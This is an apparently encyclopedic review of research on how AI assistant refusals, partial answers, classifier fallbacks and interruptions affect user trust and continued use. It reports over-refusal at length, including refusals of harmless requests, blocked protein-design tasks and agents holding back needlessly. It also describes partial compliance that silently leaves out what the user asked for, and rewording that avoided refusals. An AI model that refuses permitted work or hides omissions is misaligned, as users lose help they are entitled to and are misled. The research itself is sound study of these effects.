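# How refusals, interruptions and disclosed limits affect trust in AI assistants and their continued use

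## What counts as a refusal or an interruption, and how is trust measured?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually do what the user asks. Sometimes they decline, give only part of an answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or stop to ask a question first. These events can change how satisfied people are, how much they trust the assistant and whether they keep using it. Researchers have studied these effects with surveys, experiments and records of real conversations. Their findings are easy to misread because "refusal" refers to different events in different papers and "trust" has more than one meaning.

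### One request, several outcomes

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant how much ibuprofen her mother, who takes tablets for her blood pressure, can take for a sore knee. Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, and the leaflet in the packet gives a dose.

A *refusal* is a response that declines to do what the user asked. In a *policy refusal*, the assistant declines for reasons of safety, law or propriety, for example by replying that it does not give advice on doses. In a *capability refusal*, it declines because it lacks a tool, data or skill. If the woman attached a photo of her mother's tablets, for instance, it might reply that it cannot open images. In an *abstention*, the assistant declines a factual question because it has no answer that is certain enough. It might reply that it is not sure whether ibuprofen interferes with these tablets. The woman goes without her answer in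 every case, but the reason affects what she can do next. She can type out the label if the assistant cannot open images, but she can do little about a policy except rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

In *partial compliance*, the assistant gives general information but leaves out the part the user could act on, often without saying so. It might explain that painkillers of this kind can raise blood pressure and recommend asking a pharmacist, but give no dose. In a *fallback*, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing. This happens when a *safety classifier*, a separate automated check, flags a request or answer as risky. If it flags the woman's question about doses, she still gets an answer, perhaps a worse one, and may not notice the switch.

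An *interruption* is any event in which the assistant breaks the flow of the user's work without being asked. It might ask about the mother's age and kidneys before answering. Or an assistant in an email program might volunteer a warning about ibuprofen while the woman is writing to her sister about the knee.

The type of a refusal doesn't determine whether it was justified. *Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request that the assistant could have met. Declining to repeat what the leaflet says looks like over-refusal, but a doctor might disagree because of the blood pressure tablets. Every count of over-refusals depends on judgements like this.

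### The labels in the literature

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme for classifying refusals, with three layers based on linguistic research into how people turn each other down. The first layer classifies the response as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. Coders judge this by what the response delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The second layer records the reason given: none (a bare refusal), inability (capacity-based), the assistant's own rules (policy-based), or the harm or wrongness of the request (ethics-based). The third layer describes whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and whether it includes an apology, a reproach, an expression of concern or an offer of something else.

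A policy-based refusal, such as "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that", puts the responsibility on the provider's rules, whereas an ethics-based refusal puts it on the user by calling the request unethical. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, 77% of the replies were non-compliant. Of these, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. Because all the requests were harmful, these shares should not be assumed to hold for everyday use. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated. Statements of limitation, such as having no access to current events, made up about 7% of the turns they labelled.

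An older scheme, from Brahman and colleagues in 2024, sorts requests instead of responses. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the scheme covers unsafe requests and others that an assistant should not simply fulfil because of their context. These other requests are incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate or "humanizing" (treating the model as a person). The terms above match the two schemes only roughly.

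| Event | Closest label in the three-layer taxonomy (2026) | Closest request type in the contextual taxonomy (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | Non-compliance, policy-based or ethics-based | Unsafe |
| Capability refusal | Non-compliance, capacity-based | Unsupported, humanizing |
| Abstention | Non-compliance, capacity-based | Indeterminate |
| Partial compliance | Partial compliance, or non-compliance with an alternative | No counterpart |
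| Fallback | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Interruption | No counterpart | Incomplete, if the assistant stops to ask |

Two of these rows can cause confusion. The three-layer taxonomy classifies "I do not have sufficient information" as inability, so it groups abstentions with replies that cite missing tools. It also defines partial compliance more narrowly than some user studies do. Coders ask only whether the response gave some of the specific thing the user wanted, so general advice about painkillers in place of a dose could count as non-compliance with a helpful alternative. The same reply would be partial compliance in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how people react to different ways of declining.

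The meaning of "refusal" also varies between papers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reserves the word for requests that a system declines on safety or ethical grounds. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, use it for abstentions. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, counts refusals that cite safety, policy or capability in a single category. Comparing percentages across these papers therefore requires checking which events each one counted.

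### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review published in *Human Factors*. Their cases were autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. They define *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

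*Reliance* is what the user does: accepting the output, checking it or ignoring it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. *Perceived reliability*, meaning how often a user believes the assistant is right or will do the task, is a belief, so it comes at the start of this sequence. Circumstances often prevent the last step. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

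People also rely on things they distrust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI systems even though they described them as shallow reasoners, weak at mathematics and prone to *hallucination*, which means giving a confident answer that is false. The study explains this partly by social barriers to asking a human expert, which students did not face when asking a machine.

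Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is, so neither high trust nor heavy reliance is good in itself. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. So when a refusal lowers the trust of a user who believed everything the assistant told her, it may be a correction rather than a loss.

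Trust can also be broad or narrow, which Lee and See call its specificity. If the assistant refuses to answer the ibuprofen question, a user whose trust is highly specific would expect less help with medicine but keep using the assistant for spreadsheets, while a user whose trust is unspecific would trust the whole assistant less. A reaction to one response therefore cannot be used as a measure of trust in the system.

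Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, apply the idea of calibration to behaviour. In their review of 22 papers on people who take advice from AI, reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether reliance is appropriate, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without judging any of the advice.

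### Competence and good intentions

A person can doubt an assistant's ability or whose interests it serves. Lee and See divide the basis for trust into performance (what a system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance corresponds roughly to competence, and purpose to good intentions. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people readily attribute motives to machines that talk.

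People can find a chatbot helpful and still have doubts about the company that runs it. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) reports a four-week study of 27 young adults who used My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Most found its suggestions helpful for everyday matters such as recipes. Nearly all were unsure what Snapchat did with their data, and some suspected the company of caring mainly about profit.

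A refusal could affect trust in an assistant's competence and trust in its intentions differently. The woman with the ibuprofen question might trust the assistant's competence less because she concludes that it can't tell a sore knee from an overdose, yet trust its intentions more because she takes the refusal as a sign of care for her mother. Or she might assume that it has the answer and that the company is protecting itself from lawsuits, and so trust its intentions less without changing her view of its competence. An honest capability refusal might make the assistant seem somewhat less useful as a tool but more trustworthy as a source, because it admits its limits. These examples apply Lee and See's categories and are not experimental results.

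Researchers need separate questions to test whether people's trust in an assistant's competence and their trust in its good intentions move in opposite directions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which studied assistants that flatter and agree with their users, measured trust in performance and moral trust separately. Flattery raised both by about half a point, so the two can change together even when measured separately. Nahar and colleagues asked participants how well words such as "likable", "competent", "trustworthy" and "useful" described the assistant, and whether they intended to use it in future. The answers were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score, which can show a general change of opinion but not a trade between competence and good intentions.

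### Expectation violation

Expectancy violations theory, which the communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed for encounters between people, has been proposed as an explanation for why refusals bother users. The theory classifies an act by whether the other person expected it and whether they welcomed it. Unexpected acts draw attention, so they should affect people more than expected ones, whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Assistants comply with most harmless requests, so refusing one is both unexpected and unwelcome. What people expect depends on what they think the assistant is. Landerberg and colleagues found that participants who treated My AI as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who treated it as a social chatbot tolerated more imprecision.

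The theory does not easily explain reactions to refusals that people expect. In a 2016 laboratory study, Burgoon and colleagues found that unwelcome behaviour did no more damage when it was a surprise than when people had expected it. Similarly, Ammari and colleagues report that use in their chat logs fell at least as much after familiar statements of limitation as after unexpected errors, though they inferred the students' expectations from what the students typed next rather than asking them. Surprise may well strengthen the reaction, but not getting an answer seems to do some damage even when people expect it.

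### Four kinds of evidence

*Ratings of single responses* are collected closest to the refusal or interruption itself. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct, some false and, for most groups, a few that were abstentions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. Because the researchers decided who saw what, they could attribute differences in the ratings to the answers themselves. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, are also ratings of this kind. Such data are good for detecting annoyance and comparing replies, but they do not show whether the annoyance lasts. People in experiments also usually judge answers to somebody else's questions, have no stake in the result and sometimes, as in the study by Nahar and colleagues,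 cannot rephrase the question.

*Ratings of a whole system* are users' judgments of the assistant after a series of exchanges. They can show whether irritation with one reply has affected users' view of the assistant overall. But they average over everything the user saw, so they can hide the effect of a bad reply among good ones. The timing of the rating also matters. The median session in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues lasted under 17 minutes, which is enough for a first impression. Over four weeks with My AI, some people's trust grew and other people's declined.

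*Stated intentions* are a closer measure of *continued use*, meaning whether people keep using an assistant. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use the system again, and several of the My AI users announced that they would stop. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, describes a three-question trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But people may not act on their intentions. Someone who says they will stop using an assistant may return to it because it is built into an app they already use or because the alternative is slower.

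*Observed behaviour* avoids that problem by recording what people did. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same model will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer almost identical requests. Kireyev used this to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The data came from logs of real conversations with 15 models, which users had started for their own reasons. The measure covers only a single conversation, however, so it can't show whether someone closed their account. Another message also doesn't always mean the user is content. In one set of conversations users appeared to write more after a refusal, and Kireyev traced this to persistent people trying the refused request again. Similarly, someone who leaves satisfied after one good answer looks the same in the log as someone who leaves in disgust.

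Longer records help with some of this. The student logs in Ammari and colleagues' study span more than a year and show how use rose and fell from week to week. But each log ends when the student donated it, so the researchers had to treat that point as the end of use, even though some students may have kept using ChatGPT.

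## How often do assistants refuse harmless requests, and why?

Current assistants rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests. In some tests, they refuse fewer than one in a hundred. They refuse 6% to 45% of harmless requests that look dangerous, depending on the model and the test. On some scientific tasks, certain models have refused most harmless requests.

### Two sources of over-refusal

A harmless request can fail in two places: the model can refuse it, or a safety classifier can block it.

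After a model has learned to write, developers train it to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and helping with the rest. Nobody gives the model a complete definition of harm, so it learns whatever the harmful examples have in common, including their vocabulary and subject matter. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for uses much the same words as a thief, so the model may refuse to answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) mentions another suspected cause: the people who rate answers during training find it hard to tell a needless refusal from a proper one, so training can reward too much caution.

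Training against false answers can similarly make models decline questions they should answer. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier test of factual questions in which Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but wrongly declined 56.77% of the answerable questions.

A safety classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the developer decides what score is high enough to block. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the classifier for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Content inside the margin is very likely benign, but the classifier blocks it anyway and triggers a fallback.

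Developers and users may count mistakes differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report for the later Fable 5.1, defines a false positive as the blocking of a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Blocking a harmless request inside the safety margin is intended, so it doesn't count as a false positive, even though the block is unjustified for the user. Anthropic widened the margin for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The company says the classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Claude model.

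The balance between refusals a model writes itself and prompts a classifier blocks varies by model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six models 7,664 prompts from public test sets, most of them harmless and some harmful. Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and its classifier stopped another 794 prompts. Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had no classifier blocks on incoming prompts.

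### Test sets and current rates

In 2023, researchers released XSTest, the first test set made for over-refusal. It contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts in ten categories. Many of the prompts use figures of speech or words with two meanings. One asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but are safe. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

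Testers measure a model's refusal rate by sending it prompts and calculating the share it refuses. The rate can depend on how they identify refusals. When Jordan searched the replies for stock refusal phrases, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8% of all prompts, including harmful ones. When two other models classified the full replies, the rate was 20.9%. The phrase search gave a higher rate because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

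The table gives the judged results for four sets of harmless prompts, collected in August 2026.

| Test set | Harmless prompts | Refusals written by the model, range across six models | Opus 5: written by the model | Opus 5: blocked by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
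| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

XSTest no longer distinguishes between these models because they answer nearly all of its prompts. OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and the newer FalseReject still show differences between them.

Anthropic reports much lower refusal rates on its own set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when tested through the developer interface (API) and 0.34% on the consumer site claude.ai. The corresponding rates were 0.09% and 0.47% for Opus 5, and 0.59% and 1.54% for Sonnet 5.

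The difference between the two settings comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation on its site. With those instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests, up from 94.67% without them. It also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, which fits the trade-off between safety and over-refusal that OR-Bench found across models.

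These percentages don't measure how often people are refused in daily use. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject consist of prompts that resemble harmful ones, and most people seldom write such prompts. Haiku 4.5 refused 32.8% of OR-Bench-Hard. If one in 200 of a person's requests resembled those prompts and the model answered everything else, it would refuse about 0.16% of the requests overall.

Anthropic's figures may be too low because the company ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for 73.7% of Opus 5's refusals. Opus 5's over-refusal rate can be 0.09% or, on FalseReject, 28.7%, depending on the prompts and whether the classifier is running.

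The choice of cases also matters in tests of agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks on their own. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models decided whether to go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. But about half of the cases tested for over-refusal, so agents would probably be overcautious less often in real work.

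### Blind refusal

Most over-refusal tests count a refusal as wrong only if the request was harmless. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines requests for help breaking rules that don't deserve to be obeyed, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. The paper defines "blind refusal" as a model's tendency to decline such requests without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

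For the study, a language model wrote 1,290 requests for help with evading rules. In most, the rule had one of four defects: the authority had no right to impose it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The remaining requests concerned fair rules and served as a control. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly defective rule.

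The 18 model configurations declined 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. This figure includes flat refusals and replies that offered sympathy, general information or legal channels but not the help the user wanted. Some of the requests called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to break into a computer system. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests where the automated check found no such danger.

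The models often discussed what was wrong with a rule before declining to help. An automated judge found such a discussion in 57.5% of replies about bad rules, though human reviewers thought it overcounted. Failing to notice the injustice therefore doesn't fully explain why the models didn't help. Models that refused less often didn't necessarily have better judgement. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, compared with at most 10.8% for models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests about fair rules.

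Some of these replies may not have been over-refusals. The researchers stipulated the injustice in each case, whereas a real assistant hears only the user's side and usually can't check whether the landlord discriminated. A workaround can also create risks, such as legal trouble for the user. The automated judge recorded a separate harm of this kind in about 70% of the unhelpful replies, a share that Pattison and colleagues consider too high. Because the cases are invented, the study can't show how often people ask for such help.

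### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because harmful requests are rare, a filter that lets nearly all harmless requests through can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 99,900. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so about 84% of its blocks are unjustified.

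Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely reduce the share of blocks that are mistakes, which would still be about 83%. Justified blocks would outnumber mistakes only if the developer cut the rate of wrong flags below 0.1%, about a fifth of its original level.

At the same 0.5% rate, someone who makes 20 harmless requests has about a 9.5% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked. Each request has a 99.5% chance of getting through, so the chance that all 20 get through is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%.

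That calculation treats errors as independent, but real errors tend to repeat. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and sent them to it four more times. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% of them got a mix of answers and refusals, though more permissive ways of counting raised the share to between about 22% and 35%. Most of the other prompts were refused again, so simply repeating a refused question usually won't get an answer.

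Asking for an explanation instead of instructions or code can prevent a refusal. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases, so the topic alone had not caused them. However, an explanation may not help someone who needs the instructions.

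Errors also cluster by person, because people ask about their work. A virologist asks about viruses every day, while most people rarely do. Suppose everyone makes 20 requests, and 2% of users work on topics that trigger the filter. The filter wrongly blocks 20% of these specialists' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. The average error rate is still about 0.5%, but a specialist has about a 99% chance of at least one wrong block, compared with 2% for anyone else. Only about 4% of all users have a request wrongly blocked, less than half the share if errors were independent, but specialists have four requests wrongly blocked on average.

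### Who meets the refusals

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions that differed only in the protein: a human protein with no known security concern, one from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or organism under the strictest controls. Any difference in how a model responded to the three versions should therefore come from how risky the protein seemed.

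Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5% of the time even with the harmless human proteins. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, GPT-5.5 57.9%, and three other Claude models about a third. The remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

The refusal rate also depended on the task. The four Claude models together refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure, but 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, although that result rests on only three prompts. The models refused more often when someone could use the output more directly, much as in Jordan's rewritten requests. Researchers in this work increasingly use language models to run a chain of software tools, and a single refusal stops the chain.

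Refusing more harmless requests did not always make a model safer. Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests and 100% of those in the highest-risk group. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests, but it could not improve on Opus 4.6's rate for the highest-risk group. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the riskiest, so it separated the two groups better than any other model, though it refused fewer of the riskiest requests than the Claude models did. These rates are for models from the spring of 2026. Anthropic has since updated the biology classifier on Fable 5 so that it triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

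Coding tasks can also trigger fallbacks more often than general use does. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. Digital Applied (2026), citing the model's system card, reports fallbacks in 20.9% of trials on the coding test Terminal-Bench. On the same test, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the lower score to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

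A safeguard on Fable 5 against AI development work affected 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. If those organisations sent an average number of queries, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of them. The share was probably lower, because they probably sent more queries than average, and some of the interventions may have been justified. Even so, these organisations would have encountered the safeguard far more often than the overall 0.03% suggests.

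## How do the reason for a refusal and its wording change users' reactions?

People dislike it more when an assistant refuses because of a policy than when it refuses because it lacks the ability. They also dislike a bare "I can't help with that" more than a refusal that gives a reason or suggests an alternative. They mind least when the assistant gives general information and leaves out the details. These findings come mainly from a large set of votes and from experiments in which people rated single replies.

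### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies or declare a tie. The analysis covers only single-request conversations, so people voted on the first replies rather than on replies to later attempts to get round a refusal.

Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train and test a classifier, which then labelled all the replies. It correctly labelled 88% of the replies held back for testing. The labels separate refusals from *disclaimers*, in which the model mentions a concern or a limit but still attempts the task. In one example, the model says it does not encourage gambling and then gives the betting formulas the user wanted. The capability category covers missing information as well as missing tools, so it includes abstentions.

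| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with a policy disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a capability disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Capability refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Policy refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

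Policy refusals won half as often as capability refusals, and only 4% of the time against normal answers. Answers with a policy disclaimer won 27% of the time against normal answers, so voters seem to have minded a warning much less when help followed it. Overall, answers with a disclaimer won slightly more often than normal answers, probably because some of them were up against refusals.

The votes in Pasch's study fit the prediction that people react worse to policy refusals than to capability refusals. People might accept "I do not have access to real-time data" as a fact about the machine but take "that request is inappropriate" as a judgement on themselves. Pasch also considered the opposite prediction, that a policy refusal might earn credit as a sign of responsibility while a capability refusal shows a lack of skill.

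However, the two types of refusal followed different requests. If someone asks for the current gold price, the other model probably can't look it up either, but if someone asks for a crude joke, the other model can often write one. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in the other model's replies. Pasch's regression controlled for the type of reply the other model gave and for the length and relevance of both replies. Policy refusals still reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for capability refusals. But the regression did not control for the request itself, so it can't fully separate the effect of the reason for a refusal from the effect of the subject.

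The votes also suggest that people object more to refusals of harmless requests. Pasch ran the requests behind the policy refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity, and it flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Policy refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% when the request had been flagged, but won 7% and lost 55% when it had not. This may be partly because two models are more likely to both refuse a flagged request, which leaves the voter with no answer to prefer.

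Refusals of flagged requests were still unpopular, losing about four times as often as they won. Refusals won 15% of votes when the request concerned illegal activity, but only 5% when it involved violence or sex. Pasch warns against drawing strong conclusions from the low figures for violence and sex, because people and cultures differ in what they find acceptable.

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models word their refusals differently. A vote between two answers also doesn't measure trust. The voter sees the refusal next to a reply that often shows the request could be met, whereas most users see only the refusal. A voter might also choose the more useful answer while thinking the model that refused was more careful.

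Refusals may still affect which models people choose. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same website, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often. According to their estimates, these refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky requests, and requiring all models to refuse alike could increase proprietary models' market share. These predictions come from a statistical model of votes, and the study did not observe customers switching.

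### Why a refusal can sound like a reprimand

Linguists describe a refusal as a threat to *face*, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. It rejects what the other person wanted and limits what they can do next. People therefore tend to soften a refusal by apologising, hedging or giving an excuse. Criticism makes a refusal harsher because it adds disapproval to the disappointment.

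Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language that chatbots use when they refuse requests they treat as unsafe. Many of these refusals open with an apology and then moralise by telling the user what is "important" and what is "not appropriate". The apology acknowledges the user's disappointment, but the moral advice implies that the user has done something wrong, even if they had a harmless reason for asking.

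Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0% to 4% for models from early 2026. Across the 16 models they tested, 90% of refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% came after an explanation of the problem. The models softened refusals more often with practical help than with politeness, offering to help with something else in 55% of refusals and giving other information or guidance in 39%.

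Li and colleagues point out that an expression of concern can carry as much judgement as open criticism. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused a request about how to paralyse someone with a knife and added that anyone having thoughts about harming others should see a mental health professional. The advice might help someone who does have such thoughts, but a novelist who wanted the detail for a scene would learn that the assistant had taken them for a possible attacker.

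A moralising tone could explain why policy refusals do so badly in Pasch's data. However, neither of these language studies measured users' reactions, and Li and colleagues used only harmful requests.

### Reasons, alternatives and partial answers

Experiments can test wording more directly than votes can, because researchers choose which reply each participant sees. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) report two studies of how people perceive refusals, one about technical limits and one about policy. They compared four styles: *baseline* (a brief refusal with no reason), *factual*, *diverting* (steering the user towards something else) and *opinionated*.

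Participants found the brief refusals significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style. These results suggest that people want more than to be told the assistant won't help, and that they particularly welcome an alternative.

Zheng and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added partial compliance and full compliance. For the question about how much ibuprofen a woman's mother can take, the five types of reply might look like this:

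- **Direct refusal:** the assistant replies that it can't answer that.
- **Refusal with an explanation:** it declines because the wrong dose could harm someone with high blood pressure.
- **Redirection:** it declines to give a dose but suggests questions to ask a pharmacist.
- **Partial compliance:** it describes how such painkillers affect blood pressure but gives no dose, and it doesn't mention that it has left the dose out.
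- **Full compliance:** it gives the dose and the relevant warnings.

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each asked four chatbots two questions each. The chatbots covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all their replies in advance. Each participant received four full answers and one refusal of each type, and rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7. This produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

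The table shows the average ratings, calculated from the study's regression results. A high score is good in every column except frustration.

| Type of reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
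| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Partial compliance reduced satisfaction and intended future use less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Compared with a full answer, satisfaction fell by about 3.5 points after a direct refusal and 1.4 after partial compliance. Intended future use fell by 3.0 points after a direct refusal and 1.2 after partial compliance. The future-use figures are stated intentions, which users gave moments after a single reply.

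Explaining the refusal raised the chatbot's perceived transparency from 2.7 to 4.3, but satisfaction rose only from 2.1 to 2.8, probably because users still didn't have an answer. People who often get refusals may also tire of explanations, but studying single replies can't show whether they do.

Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation, even though the researchers had designed it to hide the refusal. Its appeal may therefore depend partly on concealment, which is a reason to hesitate before recommending it. Participants did notice some of the shortfall. When asked how far the chatbot had done what they requested, they rated partial compliance 1.3 points lower than full compliance and direct refusals 4.2 points lower.

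The Chatbot Arena votes offer some support for the idea that users prefer fuller refusals. Pasch measured each refusal's length and its relevance, or how closely its meaning matched the user's request. For policy refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning by 9 percentage points, and the same increase in relevance raised it by 1.6 points. For capability refusals, relevance added 2.5 points. Length made no clear difference, perhaps because there is less to add once a model has said that it can't, for example, see live prices.

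But length is a crude measure, because a long refusal may contain a useful alternative or a lecture. Voters also preferred longer replies in general, by 7.9 points per standard deviation of length, which is not much less than for policy refusals. The advantage of long refusals may therefore have little to do with explanations.

### Expectations and motives

An assistant usually can't tell why someone is asking a question. The same question may come from a person with a good reason or a person with a bad one, and a refusal would be unjustified only for the first. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the motive affects people's reactions by assigning participants a motive for each question. For example, a participant who asked how to light a fire without matches might have to imagine either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime.

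The study uses "alignment" in two senses. The first is a condition that the researchers assigned. In the *aligned* condition, the chatbots fully answered every question with a harmless motive and refused every question with a malicious one. In the *misaligned* condition, they did the reverse. The second is participants' rating of how closely the reply matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share and how much. Both differ from the usual meaning in AI safety, where "alignment" refers to training models to act on human values.

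Participants' ratings of the match with their expectations were by far the best predictor of their other ratings, which fits expectancy violations theory. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), this match had an effect size of 0.73 for satisfaction and 0.61 for future use. The assigned motive had an effect size of 0.00 for both.

The link between matched expectations and satisfaction is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers, because participants rated both in the same short questionnaire, straight after reading the reply. Being pleased with a reply may have led some participants to say it matched their expectations. The comparisons between types of reply are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which reply and which motive each participant received.

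Motive has a near-zero effect on average, but that average also hides a difference that matters for over-refusal. The next table gives average satisfaction for each motive, again calculated from the study's regression results.

| Type of reply | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
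| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

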